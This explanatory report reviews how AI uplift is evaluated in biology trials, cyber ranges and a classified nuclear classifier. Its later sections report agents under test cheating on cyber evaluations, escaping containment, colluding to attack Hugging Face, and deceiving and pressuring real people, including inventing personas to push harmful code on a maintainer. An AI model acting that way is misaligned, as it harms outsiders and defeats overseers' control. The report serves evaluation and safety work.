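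Because so few people finished the hardest tasks, the researchers also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. They estimated that access to AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the primary outcome. They also split the later tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one, and the group with AI access was ahead at 21 of them. The steps are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the early ones, but the pattern is hard to explain if the models gave no help. It looks as though the models helped people get started and keep going, but that eight weeks was too short, or the last steps too hard, for this to show in the number who finished.

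The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the trial's three funders and had a representative on its advisory board. Staff from several AI companies also helped design the trial. Active Site states that funders had no authority over the design. The trial's public registration, released analysis code and blinded grading also make it hard to see how the funders could have steered the result.

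### Much larger gains on computer-based tasks

Early trials of planning and research tasks found little uplift. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two from 2024 in its comparison of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift trials. RAND compared 15 small red teams with and without a model and found no significant difference. OpenAI gave GPT-4 to some of the 50 experts and 50 students in its trial and found at most mild uplift. Developers have since replaced those models many times.

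The data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio got a very different result with models from 2025. *LLM novice uplift on dual use in silico biology tasks* describes their trial with 57 novices and eight sets of biology tasks, all done at a computer. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks. Those with models could switch between several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The others could use the internet but no language models.

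According to the abstract, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, so the ratio of success rates is closer to 3.5. That is still a large effect, and the interval is well clear of 1. The paper also gives average scores on individual tasks for both groups:

| Task | Internet only | With models | Ratio | Experts |
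|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 5.4 | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 4.0 | 31.0% |
| One coding task from a biology agent benchmark | 16.7% | 77.8% | 4.7 | none |
| Long-form virology planning | 58.2% | 53.4% | 0.9 | none |

On the first two tests, novices with models did better than specialists who had the internet but no models. On the task in the last row, having a model gave no advantage. The researchers had given everyone the published paper on which that task was based, so the internet group didn't have to find the crucial source. This result fits the idea that much of the uplift on desk tasks comes from finding the right information quickly, but it is harder to interpret because the researchers accidentally left out a required part of the instructions and the models sometimes refused to help.

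The design was looser than Active Site's. Ten participants, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written questions over two months. They alternated between tasks with and without models, which controls well for differences between people but is not random assignment. The other 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition, and each typically did a single long task. Most of the written answers therefore came from ten people, and it is hard to know how well they represent anyone else. The team logged use of AI on its own platform, but partly had to trust the internet group not to open a chatbot elsewhere. None of these weaknesses seems likely to produce a fourfold difference by itself, but they could make the true uncertainty larger than the interval suggests.

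Unlike Active Site's study, this one left the models' ordinary safeguards in place. Even so, 89.6% of participants with models gave no sign of trouble getting past them.

### A laboratory pilot at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a shorter hands-on task at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. The task used harmless bacteria and took about three days. The researchers recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and randomly gave half of them OpenAI's o1 model as well as the internet.

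Three of the five people with the model finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If the model had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the model's favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, the paper gives totals of four out of five with the model and three out of five without it, but it also reports that only one more person without the model succeeded on the second try, which would make that total two. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so even a correct count would partly reflect the quality of that help.

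The scientists don't claim to have measured uplift, and they argue that future studies shouldn't try to do so by formal hypothesis testing, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and samples will nearly always be too small. They prefer to watch participants closely and record what happens at each step. Their notes include an error that a success rate would not have revealed. In an early version of the study, a model with vision and speech confidently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

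Yet careful description can't replace a control group of reasonable size. Without one, an observer who sees a novice succeed with a model can't tell whether the novice would have succeeded anyway. Active Site did both, randomising 153 people and tracking their progress step by step. The Los Alamos team's advice on choosing a task is more persuasive. If most people can finish the task without a model, the trial can't detect uplift, and the pilot's task was probably too easy for this reason. Active Site's core tasks were too hard, and hardly anyone in either arm finished them.

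### Trials inside Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic has published more human trials than any other developer. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed one from Anthropic and none from six other companies, although OpenAI had run its GPT-4 trial the year before. Anthropic's trial gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports uplift ratios of 2.53 for people with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 for people with Claude Sonnet 4. These ratios come from marks on written plans, so they don't show how many more people would have succeeded.

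Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, which it described in April 2026, by asking biologists with doctorates but no weapons background to write a complete protocol for a difficult virology procedure that scientists had already published. Six participants had only the internet, ten had the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had a version of Mythos Preview with its safeguards off. Everyone had 16 hours. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail.

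The Mythos Preview group averaged 4.3 critical failures and the Opus 4.6 group averaged 6.6. Anthropic reports that the Mythos Preview group's protocols were significantly better than the internet group's. Five runs in which the model worked alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists seem to have added little. In an earlier trial, the group using Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6, fewer than the group using its successor, Opus 4.6. Participants in the earlier trial had four days instead of three to use their 16 hours, which may explain the difference, but groups of ten could also differ this much by chance.

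No one produced a protocol free of critical failures, so uplift in the success rate was zero percentage points and the ratio, zero divided by zero, was undefined. The model did help participants make considerably fewer errors. A protocol with two critical failures is useless to someone who can't find them, but a specialist might correct it in an afternoon, so the result is more worrying if the threat model includes a specialist. Anthropic had decided in advance to consider the result notable if the average number of critical failures fell below 1.8.

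Anthropic calls another exercise an uplift trial, although it describes no control group. Ten biologists had up to 16 hours with Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic biological scenario, and outside experts judged the plans. The experts rated no plan as both highly uplifted and likely to succeed, but they had to estimate uplift by judging from experience what each biologist would have managed alone. In these evaluations, Anthropic also measures uplift against the tools available in 2023, because most people now have ordinary access to capable AI. This keeps the baseline fixed across models, but it can't show how much a new model adds to those already on the market.

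In June 2026, Anthropic repeated the scenario exercise with Claude Mythos 5, using five teams of three. Each team had a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. Every plan still had critical gaps. All five teams chose the same general kind of agent, which suggests that the model was steering them. If so, the five attempts were not really independent. Anthropic also gave the model to seven chemists with doctorates and had three others work with only the internet. It reports significant uplift over the internet-only group but gives no scores for either group.

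In one exercise, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three did not. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility. This result worried Anthropic most, even though the exercise had a beneficial goal. Anthropic took it as the strongest single sign that the model could replace rare expertise, which is what the CB-2 threshold is about.

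Every team in this exercise had the model, so the exercise compared specialists with generalists and could not measure what either group would have done without the model. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but nobody tested that estimate by doing the work unaided. The ranking is also weak evidence, because if all six teams had been equally good, two generalist teams would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

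Anthropic ran the exercise again with Claude Mythos 5.1, the model it released in September, and the two specialist teams narrowly outscored the three generalist teams. Graders could not reliably tell which submissions came from specialists, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic and the group that ran the exercise concluded that generalists largely overcome the gap in expertise, while specialists keep a modest edge because they notice technical details that the model misses. This conclusion is reasonable, and more cautious than the June result alone would have suggested. Seven of nine participants thought that they could not have completed the task without the model. If they were right, uplift was large for both specialists and generalists, but confirming this would require a comparison group without the model.

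### Why desk and laboratory results disagree

Chance explains part of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The laboratory trial's interval for the ratio extends up to 2.62, and the computer-based trial's estimate of about 3.5 is itself considerably uncertain. The two results are therefore closer than the descriptions "no effect" and "four times as accurate" suggest.

The age of the models explains almost none of the difference between the two trials. Both took place around mid-2025, and their participants used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

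The most important difference is probably what the participants had to do. On a desk task, a novice can pass on a model's answer without understanding it and get full credit. That may be much of what happened in the Scale and SecureBio study, where the models often scored higher alone than with a novice's help. On one molecular biology test, assisted novices scored 25.3% and the best model scored 49.2% by itself. In a laboratory, the novice can't just pass on an answer, because someone has to handle the cells, notice that they look unhealthy and work out why.

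Much of this skill is tacit, meaning people learn it by watching and practising and find it hard to put into words. Participants in both arms of the Active Site trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, presumably because videos show how to perform the steps by hand. Over the weeks, participants with models also lost some confidence in them, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped. On the task that depended most on choosing the right materials, participants in the model arm made their first requests sooner than those in the internet arm but asked for the correct items no more often.

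Novices may also have used the models badly. A specialist can spot a wrong answer and ask a good follow-up question, but a beginner often can't do either. In the laboratory, 40% of participants in the model arm never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. Active Site found no relationship between heavier use and success on the cell-growing task, the only task with enough successes to check. Either the amount of use is a poor measure of skill, or the models couldn't give people the help they needed. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. If the obstacle was poor prompting, uplift could rise as people get used to AI, even if the models stay the same.

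The harmless stand-in tasks bias the results in both directions. Active Site supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, and it let people work on the tasks separately. This made success easier than it would be for someone starting from nothing, but it also removed any chance for a model to help with planning and setting up. The computer-based questions were so hard that novices without models got only about one in 20 right, so a model that answers even a modest share correctly will produce a large ratio to that baseline.

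Which kind of trial is more realistic depends on the attacker. For a lone novice who has to do everything by hand, the laboratory result is the better guide, and it points to a small effect. A team that has laboratory skills but lacks specialist knowledge is more like the desk participants, for whom the evidence of uplift is much stronger. METR (2026), an independent evaluation group, published an account by one of the laboratory trial's designers, who wanted to learn whether models with expert-level benchmark scores would enable novices to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. The models of mid-2025 mostly did not, at least within eight weeks.

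That answer is already out of date. Participants got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week, and Active Site published its results in February 2026. Anthropic alone has since released several stronger generations of models, and its own protocol trial suggests that performance on the written part of the work has improved. No public laboratory trial of similar size has tested any of these newer models.

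Companies have some reason not to run a human trial on every model. Anthropic used only automated tests on Claude Opus 5, reasoning that human trials of a model that doesn't advance the frontier are unlikely to change its assessment. But Mythos 5.1 did advance the frontier in several areas, and the only human tests Anthropic described for it were red-teaming by experts and non-experts and the crop exercise. It gave no results from an internet-only group. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, by outside reviewers, urges the company to scale up its evaluations with people and to work with third parties on new ones.

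## Testing hacking ability on simulated networks

Biological tests have to use harmless stand-in tasks, but with hacking, testers can run the dangerous task itself. They build a fictional company's network on their own computers, so no real company is harmed when they tell an AI agent to break in and see how far it gets.

Testers hide a piece of data or a password where only a successful intruder could reach it, and a run counts as a success if the agent produces it. A program can check this, so nobody has to decide whether an answer looks plausible. But the check confirms only that the agent reached the goal, not that it used the skill the test was meant to measure, so someone still has to read the records of what the agent did. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's testing body, wrote in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

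A hacking agent may also act alone, typing the commands itself, whereas in biology a model gives a person text and the person does the work. Cyber tests therefore measure uplift and also autonomy, meaning how much of an attack a model can carry out without human help. If a model completes an attack by itself 30% of the time, anyone who can pay for it and point it at a target will succeed about 30% of the time, and for a complete beginner almost all of that is uplift. A skilled hacker might get more from the same model by correcting its mistakes, but a test of the model alone can't measure how much more.

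### From puzzles to whole networks

UK AISI started in 2023 by questioning models in chat. It then moved to capture-the-flag challenges, self-contained puzzles in which a model must find and use a weakness to retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

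Puzzles can also give a rough measure of progress. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses estimates of how long a human expert would need for each puzzle. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, or growing just under threefold a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

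By that point the measure was becoming unreliable. Only six of the puzzles would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The human times are also uncertain, because UK AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of the puzzles and estimated the rest.

The main weakness of capture-the-flag challenges is that each one tests a skill in isolation, which harder puzzles would not have fixed. Real intruders have to string many steps together, remember what they found on each machine, and recover from mistakes. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the challenges were too simple and unrealistic for advanced systems and represented defenders' monitoring poorly.

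Exploit-development tests also come closer to real attacks, by measuring whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack, called an exploit. Many programmers who can spot a flaw could not exploit it, and models can also be better at one skill than the other. Johnson (2026), in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking*, describes tests by the security company XBOW in which Mythos Preview was excellent at finding vulnerabilities but less effective at exploiting them. XBOW also compared models with and without access to the target's source code. GPT-5.5 without the code beat GPT-5 with it, which matters because outside attackers often can't see the code.

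Some of these tests are already saturated. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the public benchmark ExploitBench. Testers can make the task harder by replacing prepared targets with real software and hardware whose flaws nobody has found yet. A model that succeeds has then found a real vulnerability, so the test result could help attackers until the manufacturer fixes the flaw.

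The security company Irregular uses all three kinds of test, and its results for GPT-6 Astra varied with the format. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 20 of 22 isolated challenges at least once. On full attack scenarios, its average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. On real products, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. Neither model solved any rated "elite", the top level. Both models did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so human ratings are evidently only a rough guide to how difficult a challenge will be for a model.

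A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which testers measure a model's ability to combine separate hacking skills to carry out an intrusion. In UK AISI's early ranges, experts arranged machines, services and weaknesses into a chain that the agent had to work through from a starting point inside the network. Testers can record how many steps the agent completes, so even a failed run provides information about its ability.

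### What success rates, costs and limits measure

A success rate on a cyber range applies only to the model, network and rules tested. Testers usually estimate it from very few runs, because long runs are expensive. Three successes in ten attempts, for example, are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 65% at the 95% confidence level.

For an attacker who can try repeatedly, the rate for a single run understates the danger. If each run succeeds with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ runs is

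$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With $p = 0.3$, five tries give an 83% chance of at least one success. The formula overstates an attacker's chances on a real network, where a failed attempt may alert the defenders and later attempts may fail for the same reason as the first.

The cost of a run limits how many tries an attacker can afford. If a run costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, the expected spending per success is $c/p$, so a cheap, unreliable model can be a better buy than an expensive, reliable one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports UK AISI's figures for long runs on cyber ranges, all with the same length limit. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone with $85 could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times, but this helps only if the model has some chance of success. Albert Ziegler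 of XBOW told Johnson that by August 2026 cheaper models given more time could overtake the expensive ones, whereas six months earlier an open model would have got lost on a long task.

Runs are usually limited by a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. UK AISI keeps the budget for its time-horizon puzzles low, at 2.5 million tokens, so that it can compare models over time. It allowed up to 100 million on its early ranges, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the 100 million limit. A model that fails within the budget might therefore succeed for a patient attacker with more money.

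A model's hacking ability also depends on the software around it, which determines how the model uses tools and keeps track of its work. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) describes a test that the American contractor Booz Allen ran on a live network. Only Claude Mythos completed it, but adding a cheap piece of software then closed the gap between the models. The original ranking would have been a misleading basis for deciding which models needed controls, because an attacker could have added similar software.

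### First success on a small network

UK AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small company, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete the attack. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. Across all ten attempts, it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

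The network had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could at least attack small, vulnerable networks once someone had given it access, but drew no conclusion about whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which focuses on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so the test provided almost no evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems.

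A month later, UK AISI reported on a newer version of the same model, which solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, the newer one would still do at least this much better on The Last Ones by chance nearly one time in five. Its success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement much more likely. UK AISI had tested an early version before release, and that version's low score would have been out of date within weeks.

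GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports sceptics' argument that Anthropic had exaggerated, since GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber benchmarks. The similar results are a fair reason not to treat Mythos Preview as unique, but they make the general picture more worrying, because two companies reached the same ability within weeks of each other. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that UK AISI sees hacking skill increasingly emerging as a by-product of better programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't prevent it just by leaving hacking out of a model's training.

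### Success on a hardened network

By the summer, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could complete nearly all of The Last Ones, so UK AISI spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which it built with the American security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The range represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate sections for offices, network management and research. It has encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated computer for administrators and automated protection on individual machines. The designers planted no route in, so the agents could not succeed by finding an intended solution.

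UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both OpenAI models took control of the research section in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). An unrelated fault in the computing equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

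| Range | Model | Completed runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

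A model with a true success rate below about 78% would succeed twelve times in a row less than one time in 20. Twelve straight successes are therefore much stronger evidence than three in ten, though they don't prove that a model never fails. GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly mastered the small range but made no progress on this one, so the extra defences did make the task harder.

*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. These costs cover only the use of the model, not getting access to a target or finding a way around the safeguards on the public version. Even so, they are far less than a company would pay a team of specialists for the same work.

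The agents' methods surprised UK AISI as much as the score did. UK AISI gave the agents only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. The institute's chief executive wrote that it had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

### What remains unknown about defended networks

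UK AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards disabled, so the results don't reflect what the public could do with the released versions. In its view, the results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models.

An error in the range's set-up also gave the agents a better starting position than UK AISI intended, letting them reach protected internal machines without first breaking into the outer ones. Nobody knows how many runs would have succeeded without the error. The error can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, but it could have turned a mixed result into a perfect one. Repeating the test on a corrected range would be the best way to find out how much the error mattered.

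The absence of active defenders matters most. In April, UK AISI was planning future ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched the network and no person or AI responded to the attack. Intruders on a real network may have to finish before somebody notices them, so a longer run may be less likely to succeed there, as well as costing more.

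Suppose, for illustration, that defenders have a 10% chance each hour of noticing and removing an intruder. The chance of remaining undisturbed for $T$ hours is then $0.9^T$, which is about 57% for the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, 20% for its median run and 1% for GPT-6 Astra's median run. Two models that both score 100% on an unwatched network could therefore perform very differently on a watched one. The true hourly chance is unknown and surely varies widely between companies. An agent with a reason to be quiet might also take longer and set off fewer alarms.

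Zorz lists several other differences from real networks, not all of which made the attack easier. UK AISI had turned off a Windows security feature because it didn't work properly in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest updates, both of which probably helped the attacker. But the range also had no employees to trick and no forgotten old systems, which often give real intruders a way in. It was small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. More money, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the agents' results, and UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

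Good configuration and automated protection alone did not stop these two models on one small network, but this doesn't show that the models could defeat a company with a competent security team. UK AISI publishes enough about its ranges for outsiders to debate what such results show, which they can't do for the classified US benchmark.

### When agents under test attack real targets

A realistic cyber test needs a capable model with its safeguards off, a difficult goal and good tools. This combination is also risky, and several testers had accidents in the summer of 2026.

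In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with each other, and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Johnson also describes incidents at Anthropic and Meta in which models escaped the closed environments where they were supposed to work and hacked into outside systems.

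In UK AISI's own incident, the agents didn't need to escape, because the institute had deliberately given them internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. On July 28, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had been acting against real people and organisations since July 25. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. A human reviewer refused the code. Agents also sent harmful files or deceptive messages to real people, and one left messages and materials that later agents found and used.

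UK AISI stopped the tests within an hour of the alert, and its investigation found no resulting real-world harm. The agency admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on someone being careful because there was no technical barrier to prevent it.

Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (8%). Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the five other models took none. These rates are a poor forecast for other settings because most of the actions came from one sustained effort, and the runs were not independent, since later agents built on what earlier ones had left behind.

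UK AISI gives several causes. The agents persisted with a very hard task, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led them to believe that no permitted solution existed. Nobody had told them not to deceive people or use the internet against outsiders, since earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. But the mistake can't be the full explanation, because some agents did the same things when they had everything they needed to solve the task properly. UK AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that their targets were real. The incident was mostly a failure of containment if they thought everything was part of the simulation, but it is more troubling evidence about the models if they knew otherwise.

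The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. No system monitored the evaluation as it ran, so the institute's general security monitoring caught the problem only after three days.

### The changes before testing resumed

UK AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and, with support from the NCSC, changed how it runs them. On October 1, UK AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had finished the first phase of this work and could resume most of its testing.

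The first change is tighter control of internet access. Agents used to have access by default in these tests, but staff now have to justify it, and network controls restrict where the agents can go. An agent that can't reach a tool it needs may score lower than it would if a real attacker were using it, because attackers can use the whole internet. UK AISI aims to keep the tests as realistic as it safely can, but any restriction that would have stopped the July incident must also remove some options that a criminal would have.

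UK AISI has also introduced real-time monitoring of evaluations, which can flag or block actions outside the task. In July, this might have stopped the agents when they first contacted a stranger instead of three days later.

Finally, staff now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may try to go beyond its task, and they limit in advance what it could affect. They also check that each task's instructions are correct and that the agent can solve it by the intended route. This should remove one of the pressures behind the July incident, although a range like Zero Energy has no planted route and therefore no intended solution to check.

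The new arrangements soon had to contain more capable models. On September 28, three days before it announced the resumption, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra attempted unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. UK AISI ran GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy from November 10 to 13, when the range still had the set-up error that gave the agents extra access.

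## Testing nuclear knowledge in a Top Secret cloud

Nuclear knowledge is harder to test than hacking because many of the facts needed to grade a model's answers are Restricted Data, which is secret from the moment it exists. Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) therefore put the model inside a classified system and let only a carefully written summary of the lessons leave it. This is the best-documented case of testing under formal classification, although they have published far more about the resulting classifier than about the tests.

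### Moving the model to the secrets

Anthropic used an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, to prepare Claude for government use. NNSA staff began red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot that Axios reported would run until February 2025.

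In that environment, weapons specialists could ask questions that contained secrets, but any secrets in the questions or the model's answers had to stay on the classified system. Developers normally study transcripts to find out what went wrong, but employees without clearances could not read the most important ones.

Neither Anthropic nor the NNSA has published how many testers took part, what kinds of questions they asked, how they scored the answers or whether they had a version of Claude with its safeguards turned off. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude knew anything that worried the NNSA. Anthropic told Axios that it planned to share its findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests, but the public has not seen those findings.

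The NNSA sent back a list of risk indicators, which are signs that separate potentially concerning conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency based the list on its red-teaming and kept it at a classification level that it could share with the company. Anthropic could then learn what to look for without learning which of Claude's answers had been right.

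### Building a classifier without sharing secrets

Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the list into a classifier that sorts nuclear conversations as they happen, much as a spam filter sorts email. Testing it was difficult because the NNSA could not share classified examples, and Anthropic did not want to give a national security agency its users' conversations.

Anthropic and the NNSA tested the classifier on invented conversations. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, and Anthropic used them to generate several hundred more, some concerning and some benign. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the expected labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier based on that feedback and repeated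 the process.

This probably worked because labelling a question reveals much less than grading an answer. An official can say that a conversation is about weapons development without revealing whether any technical claim in it is true, so officials who may not comment on the accuracy of suspected secrets can still help to train a filter.

One weakness of the method is that the same indicators shaped both the classifier and the prompts that tested it. If the NNSA left a subject off the list because even mentioning it would reveal too much, that subject was probably missing from the test as well, so the classifier could score well despite the gap. The NNSA could check for such gaps privately, but neither side has described such a check.

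### What 96% accuracy means

In August 2025, Anthropic announced that the classifier had labelled 96.2% of the synthetic prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. The company called these results preliminary.

Readers can use these three figures to work out roughly what was in the test. Because every error was a missed concerning prompt, the overall error rate of 3.8% must equal the miss rate of 5.2% multiplied by the share of prompts that were concerning. That share is

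$$\frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73.$$

If the test had exactly 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| Type of prompt | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 219 | 208 | 11 |
| Benign | 81 | 0 | 81 |

The detection rate is fairly precise for prompts of this kind, with a 95% interval of about 91% to 97%. The false-alarm rate is much less certain, even though none of the 81 benign prompts was flagged. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6% of benign prompts would still have about a one in 20 chance of flagging none of the 81. To show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 0.1%, Anthropic would need to test about 3,000 benign prompts without a false alarm.

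Both figures may also overstate how well the classifier works. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used synthetic prompts for training as well as testing. A classifier tends to do better on material that resembles its training data than on what real users type.

### Why most flags would be false alarms

About three-quarters of the test prompts were concerning, but in ordinary use almost no conversations are. This changes what a flag means, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 100 of 10 million conversations are concerning, and that the classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It will flag 95 concerning conversations and about 10,000 harmless ones, or 10,095 altogether. The chance that a flagged conversation is really concerning is

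$$\frac{95}{10{,}095} \approx 0.0094,$$

or slightly under 1%. The flag is still useful, because it raises the chance from one in 100,000 to about one in 106. That is a good reason to review the conversation and a very poor one to accuse the user of anything.

Overall accuracy is also the wrong figure to quote for rare events. The classifier in this example would be right about 99.9% of the time, but a useless classifier that never flagged anything would be more accurate, at 99.999%.

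Fewer false alarms would help reviewers much more than better detection. If the classifier caught all 100 concerning conversations, reviewers would gain five real cases and still face 10,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.01% of harmless conversations instead of 0.1%, the number of flags would fall from 10,095 to 1,095. At five minutes a flag, that would cut review time from about 840 hours to about 90.

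A second check can achieve much the same result. If it dismissed 99% of the false alarms and kept 90% of the real cases, reviewers would be left with about 100 false alarms and 86 real cases. Nearly half of the remaining flags would be correct, but the second check would wrongly dismiss another nine or ten concerning conversations.

### What happened on real traffic

Anthropic deployed the classifier on some Claude conversations, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards, and found real conversations harder to classify than the synthetic prompts. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic cleared them with "hierarchical summarization", a second step that reviews several flagged conversations together for more context.

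The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were running routine tests and didn't know it was there. This shows it was working in live use. But the testers used deliberately concerning prompts, so the episode is weak evidence that the classifier would catch someone who disguises the purpose of each question or spreads the questions over several accounts.

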